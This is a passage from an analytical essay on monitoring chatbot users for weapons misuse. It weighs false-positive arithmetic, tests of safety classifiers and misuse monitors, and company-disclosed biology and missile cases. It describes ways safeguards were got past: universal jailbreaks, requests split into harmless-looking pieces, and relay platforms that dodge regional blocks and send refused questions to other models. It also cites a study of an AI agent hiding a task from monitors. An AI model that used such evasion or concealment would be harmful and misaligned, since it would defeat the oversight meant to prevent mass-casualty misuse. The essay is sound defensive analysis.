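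A committee of the US National Research Council then reviewed the field in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It concluded that automatic identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Investigators without a clear idea of what a threatening pattern looks like would exhaust themselves on false leads. The committee still saw a use for searches based on known patterns, including those from past plots, because such searches would put terrorists at a disadvantage by forcing them to try unproven methods. It found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the programmes already in use.

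Today's language models could have much lower error rates of both kinds than anything available in 2008, because a conversation can state a purpose outright, which a credit card record can't, and a model can judge a question in context. But the committee's complaint about "ground truth", meaning confirmed cases to test a system against, still applies. There are too few known weapon planners among chatbot users to directly measure how often a monitor catches them.

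### What people can read

The precision formula doesn't depend on whether a person or software reads the text. A human reader with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly suspect as many innocent users as software with the same rate. Access to more text helps only if it raises sensitivity or lowers the false positive rate. This counts against critics who treat human access as a solution in itself. But defenders of privacy-preserving monitoring can't cite false positives only against human review, because a fully automated system that bans people also produces them, and no employee checks them.

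Human reviewers also cannot read everything. If a reviewer needs five minutes to judge one user's week of conversations, covering 1.2 billion users would take about 2.5 million full-time reviewers. Covering the 1.2 million users flagged by the first stage would take 2,500 reviewers, and covering the 1,300 left by an ideal second stage would take three.

It therefore makes sense to start from the number of reviewers available. At that pace, ten reviewers could check 4,800 users a week. The software ranks all users by how suspicious they look and sends the reviewers the top 4,800, which fixes the false positive rate at about 1 in 250,000. It is still unknown how many of the 100 weapon-seekers are among them. The National Research Council expected agencies to set their thresholds roughly this way, according to their resources.

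Reviewing a small, fixed share of traffic may be enough if a weapon project takes many requests and each has an independent chance of being caught, since the monitor has to catch only one. If a planner makes 50 dangerous requests and each has a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance that at least one does is 92%. But a planner whose cover story gets past the monitor once will probably get past it with the same story 50 times, and then his chance of being noticed stays closer to 5%.

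A small share of messages can also be a very large number. If 1.2 billion users each send 50 messages a week, reviewing 0.1% of the messages means reading 60 million a week. At the same rate, a specialised biology service that receives a million messages a week would review only 1,000. Reviewing a fixed share is therefore practical for narrow, hazardous services but not for a general chatbot.

In either case, reviewers will mostly read innocent people's conversations. Harper (2007) told the same Senate committee as Taipale that false positives would expose Americans to investigation for entirely lawful behaviour. The National Research Council went further and called privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". No profile is perfect, so analysts will always see some innocent people's records.

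Staging can at least limit how much they see. Taipale suggested hiding identities during the early stages, when the system dismisses most people, and requiring permission to reveal more. The computer scientist Teresa Lunt had proposed a similar "privacy appliance", run independently of the government, with restricted access and a permanent log. Fienberg was sceptical in *Homeland Insecurity* (2004) because nobody had publicly shown a working prototype. Anthropic's controls on access to retained conversations have some of the same features. Such controls reduce unnecessary exposure, but they don't improve the precision of the flags.

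### What happens after a flag

If only one flag in 12,000 is correct, the result could be acceptable or disastrous, depending on what the company does with each flag. As a rough rule, acting on a flag is worthwhile if the expected benefit of acting against a misuser is more than 12,000 times the harm of acting against an innocent person. Refusing to answer one question about a pathogen could easily meet this test, but sending the police to someone's home would be much harder to justify.

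The table shows the corresponding false positive rates. The weekly limits are assumptions for illustration, and the limit for human review is the capacity of the ten reviewers described above.

| Response to a flag | Assumed limit on innocent users affected each week | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one answer | 1.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Suspend the account | 12,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
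| Open a file for human review | 4,800 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Call the police | 12 | 1 in 100 million |

Different limits would change the last column, but the gap between the first and last rows would still be enormous. A mistaken refusal, like the card company's phone call, does little harm. The user can often correct it by rephrasing, although a misuser can rephrase too.

Modest precision can be enough to justify a moderately intrusive check. Taipale cites a 1971 case in which an American court accepted the use of a behavioural profile to select airline passengers for searches, although only 6% of those selected were armed. The two-stage monitor would be slightly more precise than that if its stages really were independent. But Taipale wanted such results to start inquiries and never to serve as proof. The National Research Council was stricter and opposed any arrest, search or denial of rights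 based on a data-mining result alone.

The critic can reply that a biological attack might kill so many people that stopping it would justify even 12,000 mistaken inquiries. That calculation has to include the chance that an inquiry would stop an attack. Some people seeking weapons would fail without any inquiry, and some would have an innocent explanation ready. Mistaken inquiries also weaken security because, as Jonas and Harper argue, they take investigators away from genuine leads.

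A company can set a different threshold for each action. It can refuse to answer the most suspicious 0.1% of users, send only the top few thousand to reviewers, and call the police only when a reviewer finds evidence that the software did not already have.

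## How well automated monitors do in controlled tests

Few known weapon planners are available to test a monitor on, so companies and researchers pay people to attack safeguards or have an AI system write dangerous conversations for a monitor to judge. Most of these tests measure whether safeguards block dangerous answers. Far fewer measure whether a monitor would identify the attacker among other users.

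### Classifiers that stop dangerous answers

People have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with written rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and the team trained the classifiers on those. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

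Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They argue that a novice would need one because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype, offering up to $15,000. The testers had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

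The prototype refused far more requests than a company could tolerate in a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more lenient version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this more lenient version.

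*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which people attacked systems that were lenient enough to deploy. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
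|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The probe in the last row is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. It adds almost no computation because it reuses activity the model has already produced, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The reduction in computation is large and certain, but the gain in security is less certain because a single jailbreak is too few to estimate a rate from. If the newest design were no better than the oldest, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one jailbreak in that many attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

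The refusal rate has also fallen less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they measured a system of the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. On a service with 60 billion messages a week, 0.05% would still mean 30 million refusals a week, far too many if each one also led to a ban.

Cunningham and colleagues also found some evidence that the two stages make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. These results cover only errors on attacks, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

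### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, a safety report released with the product in July 2025, gives separate results for the two stages of a biology monitor. A fast classifier flags messages about biology. A slower reasoning model then determines which category of biological threat, if any, the content falls into and whether the user may see it.

| Stage | Test set | Sensitivity | Precision |
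|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Examples resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the two stages miss different messages, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous messages as hard to detect as those in the second test. The hard cases included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline questions about dual-use research. Blatant requests should be easier to catch, but a new jailbreak could be harder. The reasoning monitor's precision on its test set is a poor guide to its precision in deployment, because dangerous messages are far rarer in real traffic.

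The model also provides protection of its own. Without the monitor, it responded safely to 88% of hard prompts written by testers with biosafety-related PhDs and to 97% of a filtered sample resembling real traffic. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, describes the model and monitor as moderately robust based on these figures but warns that sophisticated users may succeed more often.

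The tests with people give some support to that warning. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided after review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three ways past some of its defences, but none past all of them.

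### Detectors that anyone can use

Firms that build on someone else's model can use a ready-made misuse detector. Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared several in early 2025 and described the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. They tested the detectors on 990 plain prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and on more than 5,000 disguised versions.

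The specialised detectors did badly. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct questions in some highly dangerous categories, including chemical and biological weapons. Some detectors had learned to recognise jailbreak formats instead of harmful content, and would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was written as a known jailbreak. General-purpose models did better when given only an instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign.

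The comparison was a little unfair to products built only to spot jailbreaks. Each of the 11 categories of harm probably had only about 30 direct harmful questions, and CeSIA had no access to the AI companies' own monitors. Still, the result supports the decision by Anthropic and OpenAI to build their monitors from capable language models. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a question it had classed as harmful or refused one it had classed as benign, which is a reason to keep the monitor separate from the model that answers.

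### Tasks spread over many requests

A detector that checks one message at a time assesses each step of a project separately. Suppose a project requires answers to seven questions, and 1% of biology students ask each one in a given month. If asking one question doesn't affect the chance of asking another, a monitor that flags any of the seven will flag nearly 7% of students. Almost no students will ask all seven, so the combination is much more informative than any single question. Real students ask related questions, so the combination is less rare than this example suggests. A monitor can use the combination only if it has access to the earlier questions.

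*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests defences against an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them. The weak model can't answer the test questions, and the strong one refuses to when asked directly. Splitting the work into smaller requests got the attacker more help than previous methods did, and detectors that examined single prompts tended to miss the attack. Defences that tracked all of a user's requests showed promise.

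Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much more misuse a monitor catches when it can see earlier messages. They used 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had each split into three to 13 harmless-looking requests, along with 583 harmless counterparts. An AI model played the assistant and simulated the tools it used. In the main test, the same model also scored the conversations for suspicion, and the researchers repeated the central comparisons with other models as monitors. At a threshold that flagged up to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the assistant's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, while a monitor that saw the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

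This is good evidence that context helps, but a 10% false positive rate is far too high for finding the few people who attempt catastrophic misuse. A monitor that does well at 10% may do much worse at 0.001%, and the benchmark doesn't test any rate close to that.

Pramod and colleagues wanted a monitor's first flag to come after the assistant's first harmful act but before it completed the task. The monitor that caught 96% managed this in only 17% of harmful conversations, mostly because it flagged too early. Most of the models tested, when used as monitors, also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the assistant did nothing harmful. Such flags can be mistakes in a system that interrupts the assistant, but a company looking for dangerous users might want to know about harmful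 requests that its model refused, and might welcome an early warning.

Showing a monitor more text doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Arike and colleagues in which monitors of AI agents often did better when they saw less. They also cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that only saw more history missed the task, but one that kept a record of growing suspicion caught it. Both studies concern misbehavior by AI systems, not misuse by people, but they suggest that how a monitor uses the history matters as much as how much of it the monitor sees.

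### Memory across an account

A person can also spread a project over weeks and many separate conversations. Anthropic faced a similar problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website, or from someone running a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the monitor that Anthropic built in response:

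1. A language model condenses each exchange, which can be very long, into a few hundred words or fewer, recording what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern of use. It assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that support its conclusion.
3. Staff review the reports that look most harmful. If they agree with a report, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

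Unlike Clio, this system examines one user in depth, so it could notice an isolated actor. It can also flag harms that its instructions do not specifically mention, as it did in one case with attempts to buy components and chemical ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These scores measure how well a model summarises a conversation, not how many misusers the system finds. The reports on whole users are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable", but the checks they describe began with reports that looked harmful. Such checks can reveal false alarms but not missed misusers, whose reports would look harmless. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they found in real use was a limited amount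 of advertising spam.

OpenAI tested more directly whether monitoring can find people by running two days of its red-team testers' traffic through its enforcement system, which uses both software and human reviewers. The system sent every tester active in those two days to the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This supports the claim that someone who repeatedly seeks dangerous biology information will be detected. But the testers' job was to extract dangerous material, and OpenAI doesn't report telling them to avoid detection. It also doesn't report how many innocent users were in the same queue, so the test doesn't show the system's precision.

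Later safeguards make more use of information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which harmful intent can be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI can also flag users as potentially high-risk without banning them, and the model can then apply stricter rules in their later conversations. Under the stricter rules for biology, the model scored 97.7% on OpenAI's measure of safe answers.

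All of these methods require stored information, though not always the same kind. A monitor that tracks an account over time needs some way to tell which conversations came from the same user. It could otherwise keep only a suspicion score or a list of warnings, which would take little space but lose details that might matter later. Summaries keep more detail, and they can be as sensitive as the original conversations because they are meant to state what the user wanted. Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries and original conversations. Human review that involves checking a summary's citations also requires keeping the full conversations. OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, and a monitor whose records were erased every night would miss most of that pattern.

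### Whether determined attackers get past anyway

Defenders of privacy-preserving monitoring argue that giving up more privacy gains little, because determined attackers will also evade monitors that read content. Experts have got past such monitors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table of classifiers above, although nobody inside the programme had. Nobody in a similar programme has found one for the newest design, but given the earlier result, this is weak evidence that none exists.

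These results count against both the defender's position and the critic's. An attack that gets past automated reading evades the defender's best tool for finding individuals and keeps the conversation from reaching the human reviewers the critic relies on.

The successful attackers also had advantages that most misusers would lack. The Institute could see the monitor's private reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policies. It worked through four rounds, and OpenAI patched all seven attacks. The experts who beat Anthropic's system needed substantial effort and automated tools. The testers in Anthropic's programme also didn't face the usual consequences of failed attempts, such as a ban. They found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and a company that linked even a small fraction of them to an account would have plenty of evidence to ban it.

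Tests with novices are fairly reassuring. OpenAI gave one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin to people with technical training outside biology. Each person took one quiz with ordinary internet resources and the other with access to ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. Average scores on abrin were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on anthrax they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The study had enough participants to detect only a large effect, and it found none. However, no group used a model without safeguards, so the safeguards may not explain the result.

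OpenAI also cites this result as evidence that users are unlikely to learn much by combining harmless-looking answers from separate sessions. An hour-long quiz is a poor test of that, because a real attacker could spend months collecting answers. A novice also doesn't need to invent a jailbreak if he can copy one that an expert has published, which is why OpenAI watches social media for jailbreaks.

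The tests are much less informative about the skilled planner. An attack counts as universal only if it works on most or all of a set of questions, because a novice would need help with everything. Someone with training may need help with only two or three steps, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers extracted some harmful information. A skilled planner can also tolerate a less reliable model. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A biologist could discard many of the resulting wrong answers that a novice might follow. The planner may not need to attack the monitor at all if his questions are ones that biologists ask every day.

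A state team would have more time and people than the expert testers, so it should be able to do at least as well, and it is prudent to assume that it can get past any of these classifiers. It also has the least need to get past them, since it already employs people who know the answers. The tests therefore support using automated monitors against novices but give little reason to rely on them against a state.

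### What the test sets leave out

The human attackers in these tests were working for pay or out of professional interest, not because they wanted a weapon, and they were rewarded for getting answers rather than for going unnoticed. Someone planning a real attack might give up after one refusal or ask carefully worded questions for a year. Either pattern would look quite different from a tester making hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

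Synthetic conversations have a similar weakness. A single AI model wrote nearly all the text in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, apart from the original requests. They warn that good performance suggests a monitor will catch unintentional abuse but is not evidence of "robustness to an intentional adversary". Their list of harms is also necessarily incomplete, so they expect their results to overestimate real-world safety.

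Sensitivity in deployment is therefore unknown. A figure such as 84% describes one monitor on one set of examples, and it counts messages or responses, not people. Estimating the share of weapon planners caught would require knowing how many revealing messages a planner sends and whether a disguise that works once keeps working, neither of which these experiments measured.

None of these tests measured what human reviewers add. OpenAI combined software and human reviewers in its two-day trial but did not report separate results for each. Anthropic compared its software's verdicts with human judgements and used the results to improve the software, but published no figures.

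A better experiment would give testers ordinary accounts for several months and a harmless project that resembles a dangerous one, and pay them only if they finish without a ban. The software would have to find the testers among real biology students, and reviewers would have to judge accounts without knowing which belonged to testers. The experiment would measure both false alarms and missed detections, but it would still depend on the testers guessing correctly how discreet someone planning a real attack would be.

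## Biological research cases that an AI company found and disclosed

AI companies have published very few cases from real use, which, unlike tests, don't rely on guesses about how an attacker would behave. The main exception for biology is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers misuse, from hacking to dating scams, that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biological research. To Anthropic's knowledge, it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

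The users in all five cases were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. None of them is the isolated planner at the centre of this dispute, but the cases are still useful because they record what a deployed monitor detected, what it let through, and what investigators learned by looking further.

### A blocked grant application

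The best-documented case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus to give it new or stronger properties, which is known as gain-of-function research. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic still investigated further because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the research at a military institute.

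The investigation uncovered a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform routed its traffic through American servers to get around the regional block and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. But its developers did some of their own work outside that service, through resold and fake accounts. They described the scientists as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals, and had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

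Anthropic writes that the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform. That suggests investigators could read it only because it took another route, though the company doesn't say so explicitly. A classifier can block a request without anyone storing it, but investigators would have had a much harder time tracing the platform without a record of what its developers had written.

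Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform again using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

After the operator returned, investigators saw that the developer was changing the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. A test of the new version failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, and the developer described it to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

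The chikungunya research had also moved forward, and Claude helped to edit documents reporting the results. They emphasised the functions that the virus had lost, although the grant application had proposed to enhance it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new wording disguised the work or described it accurately. A monitor with access only to the later documents would have had less reason for concern than one that had also retained the application.

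### What the classifier let through

The second case, also from May 2026, involved a scientist who studied how bird flu adapts to mammals. The scientist connected from an unsupported region through an American virtual private server, which hid their location, and used an email address with an automatically generated name. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up the research.

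Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to this user. All the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models. The company credits its classifiers with keeping the scientist off its stronger models, but it doesn't describe any blocked attempts to use them, so this case is weaker evidence for the classifiers than the chikungunya case.

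Reading the messages more closely helped Anthropic judge how serious the case was. Investigators concluded that Claude had mostly provided clerical help, and inferred from how the scientist labelled data that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

In the third case, the account looked suspicious for several reasons. Someone had created it from a random email address shortly before using it, and the operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a relay that resold Claude to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it within days. One customer was applying for a grant for research at a state-linked laboratory on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

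The classifier didn't stop this, because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The application was also finished so quickly that even a human reviewer who opened a flag the same afternoon would probably have been too late.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One scientist built an atlas of venom components, and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and antidepressants. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

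The classifier let most of this work through, which Anthropic says was by design. It built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

Much of the context came from the scientists' own conversations with Claude. The venom researcher told Claude enough to reveal that a state supported the work, and investigators linked it to international assessments that had raised concerns about research on such toxins in the same place. The request for vagueness in the toxin case was another warning sign, although scientists can have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases in May 2026, citing evasion of its regional restrictions rather than the biology. It doesn't report whether the users in these two cases, or in the bird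 flu and poxvirus cases, came back.

### Why more reading did not settle intent

Anthropic says these cases are less simple than ones in which harmful users state their purpose or ask about something only a weapon-maker needs. It argues that users who do either are probably not very sophisticated. Like OpenAI, it expects a skilled user's warning signs to appear only across several exchanges.

Some users may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the truth only after promotion to an inner circle. A monitor that read everything these scientists wrote before their promotion would have found a sincere interest in basic research. An isolated actor, by contrast,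 knows what he intends, even if he never tells a chatbot.

Outside experts disagreed about what the five cases meant. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that studying these pathogens was not suspicious on its own because all of them already threaten public health. A military institute's involvement did not imply a weapons programme either, since the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. The evasion could indicate secrecy, or it could mean that scientists wanted the best available tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked for anonymity, told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks to obtain the same help as their American and European colleagues.

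Two former American officials who reviewed the findings before publication were far more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

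Anthropic's investigators could not determine intent even with far more material than one flagged conversation, which is a problem for the critic who expects human review to reveal it. Koblentz said he would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Users sometimes mention their employer or their funding to a chatbot, as some of these scientists did, but the rest of this information has to come from elsewhere.

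A broader classifier would not distinguish harmful from legitimate intent either, because it would also block more legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a polemical blog post from June 2026, complains that these launch safeguards would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic concedes that in highly technical fields a classifier cannot allow every beneficial use while preventing every harmful one.

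### A search that began with institutions

Anthropic also searched by who the users were instead of what they had asked. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates the finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. Anthropic doesn't say how many had notable dual-use potential or how much of the review was automated.

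Starting from a short list of institutions avoids the many false alarms that come with screening everyone, and a small team can examine 35 projects properly. But most of the scientists in the search were doing ordinary work, which Anthropic examined because of where they were employed. The search would also miss anyone who had successfully hidden an affiliation, and an isolated actor may have no affiliation.

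### Whether the same signals would expose an isolated actor

According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected the scientists in each of the five cases of having ties to a government or military in a banned country, deliberately hiding their location and identity, or both. Someone planning alone in a country where Claude is available might have no such ties and might not hide their location or identity.

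| Signal in the five cases | Would an isolated actor produce it? |
|---|---|
| Connection from a blocked region | Only if he lives in one |
| Account linked to a reseller or account farm | Only if he hides his identity that way |
| Grant application, progress report or named institution | Probably not |
| Classifier block | Yes, if he asks plainly about a known weapon |
| Weeks of related questions | Yes, if he relies on the model for that long |

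A company can check locations and login records without reading conversations, which helps it detect resellers and users in banned regions while protecting privacy. To catch someone working alone from an ordinary account, it would have to rely on what that person writes. The chikungunya case is the only one of the five in which Anthropic clearly reports that it first noticed the problem from the content of conversations.

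The same publication describes a case closer to the critic's concern, though it involves conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid their purpose and split the work so that no single session revealed it. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but the group had already test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

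This is good evidence that investigators can recognise a hidden weapons project when they look across sessions, but they can be late. The group already had a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so the ban could not undo all the help it had received. Missile guidance also has fewer innocent explanations than virology, so investigators might not recognise a biological plot as easily.

These cases can't show what share of misusers Anthropic catches, because they don't include the ones it missed. They also aren't a random sample of those it caught, since Anthropic published the most notable and novel cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many other users its investigators examined and cleared, so the precision of its monitoring is also unknown.

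### How far Anthropic's conclusion follows

Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will "necessarily require account and institutional signals" to verify users, along with data retention to identify misuse. These cases strongly support verifying users, because three of the five involved research that the classifier was not built to stop. They offer more limited support for retention. Stored conversations helped investigators trace the platform and follow the chikungunya research over time, but they did not let the company distinguish a weapon-maker from a scientist.

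The cases also don't show whether employees need to read the conversations themselves. Software that links conversations could have flagged that a grant application named a military institute, or that a user wanted to keep a toxin's identity vague. Anthropic doesn't compare what its staff noticed with what such software would have flagged.

Anthropic has an interest in presenting its monitoring favourably. It was planning to offer its shares to the public that autumn, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press report published by WDBO. Stricter identity checks would also help it enforce its regional restrictions. But it admits that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude helped write the code for sending sensitive questions elsewhere. Recommending retention is also not simply good marketing, because retention is unpopular with business customers,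 whose objections had led Anthropic to drop its own rule.

Outsiders can't check the cases because Anthropic, with good reason, withholds the details that would identify the scientists or their methods. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out in a LinkedIn post quoted by Gounder that those efforts were voluntary. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were making value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight.

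These reactions were mostly about weapons and regulation, not the scientists' privacy. Yet Anthropic examined unpublished grant applications and progress reports, and in the chikungunya case it passed its findings to governments. Anthropic also argues that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value, which could inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. On that view, monitoring both guards against misuse and gathers intelligence about foreign research, and a scientist could accept the first use but object to the second.

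No other AI company appears to have published comparable biology cases by early October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a propaganda network, as does a later OpenAI report covered in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Propaganda has to reach the public, so investigators can find evidence of it outside the chatbot. OpenAI's August investigation, for example, began with social media posts. Someone planning an attack with a weapon doesn't need to post anything. OpenAI's nearest equivalent for biology became public through journalists. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make such weapons.

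## What happened after companies flagged dangerous users

The Journal's July 2026 investigation found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI banned their accounts but did not tell the police, according to the Journal's sources. The dispute is over how OpenAI responded after detecting these users.

### Hundreds of questions about poisons and pathogens

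According to Pearl, OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate". The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. The bans came too late to keep the information from those users, though they may have stopped further questions.

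OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse such requests and reports conversations to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm. American law does not generally require the company to report such conversations, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. People had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the hundreds of flagged users were serious. Someone who asks about a poison may be planning a murder, contemplating suicide, writing a novel or testing the chatbot. The published accounts don't separate these cases or give the number of users who asked about weapons that could kill many people. A small team could check a few hundred users within days, so a shortage of reviewers was probably not the obstacle. It was harder to decide which users, if any, to report.

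### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and apparently shot herself, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

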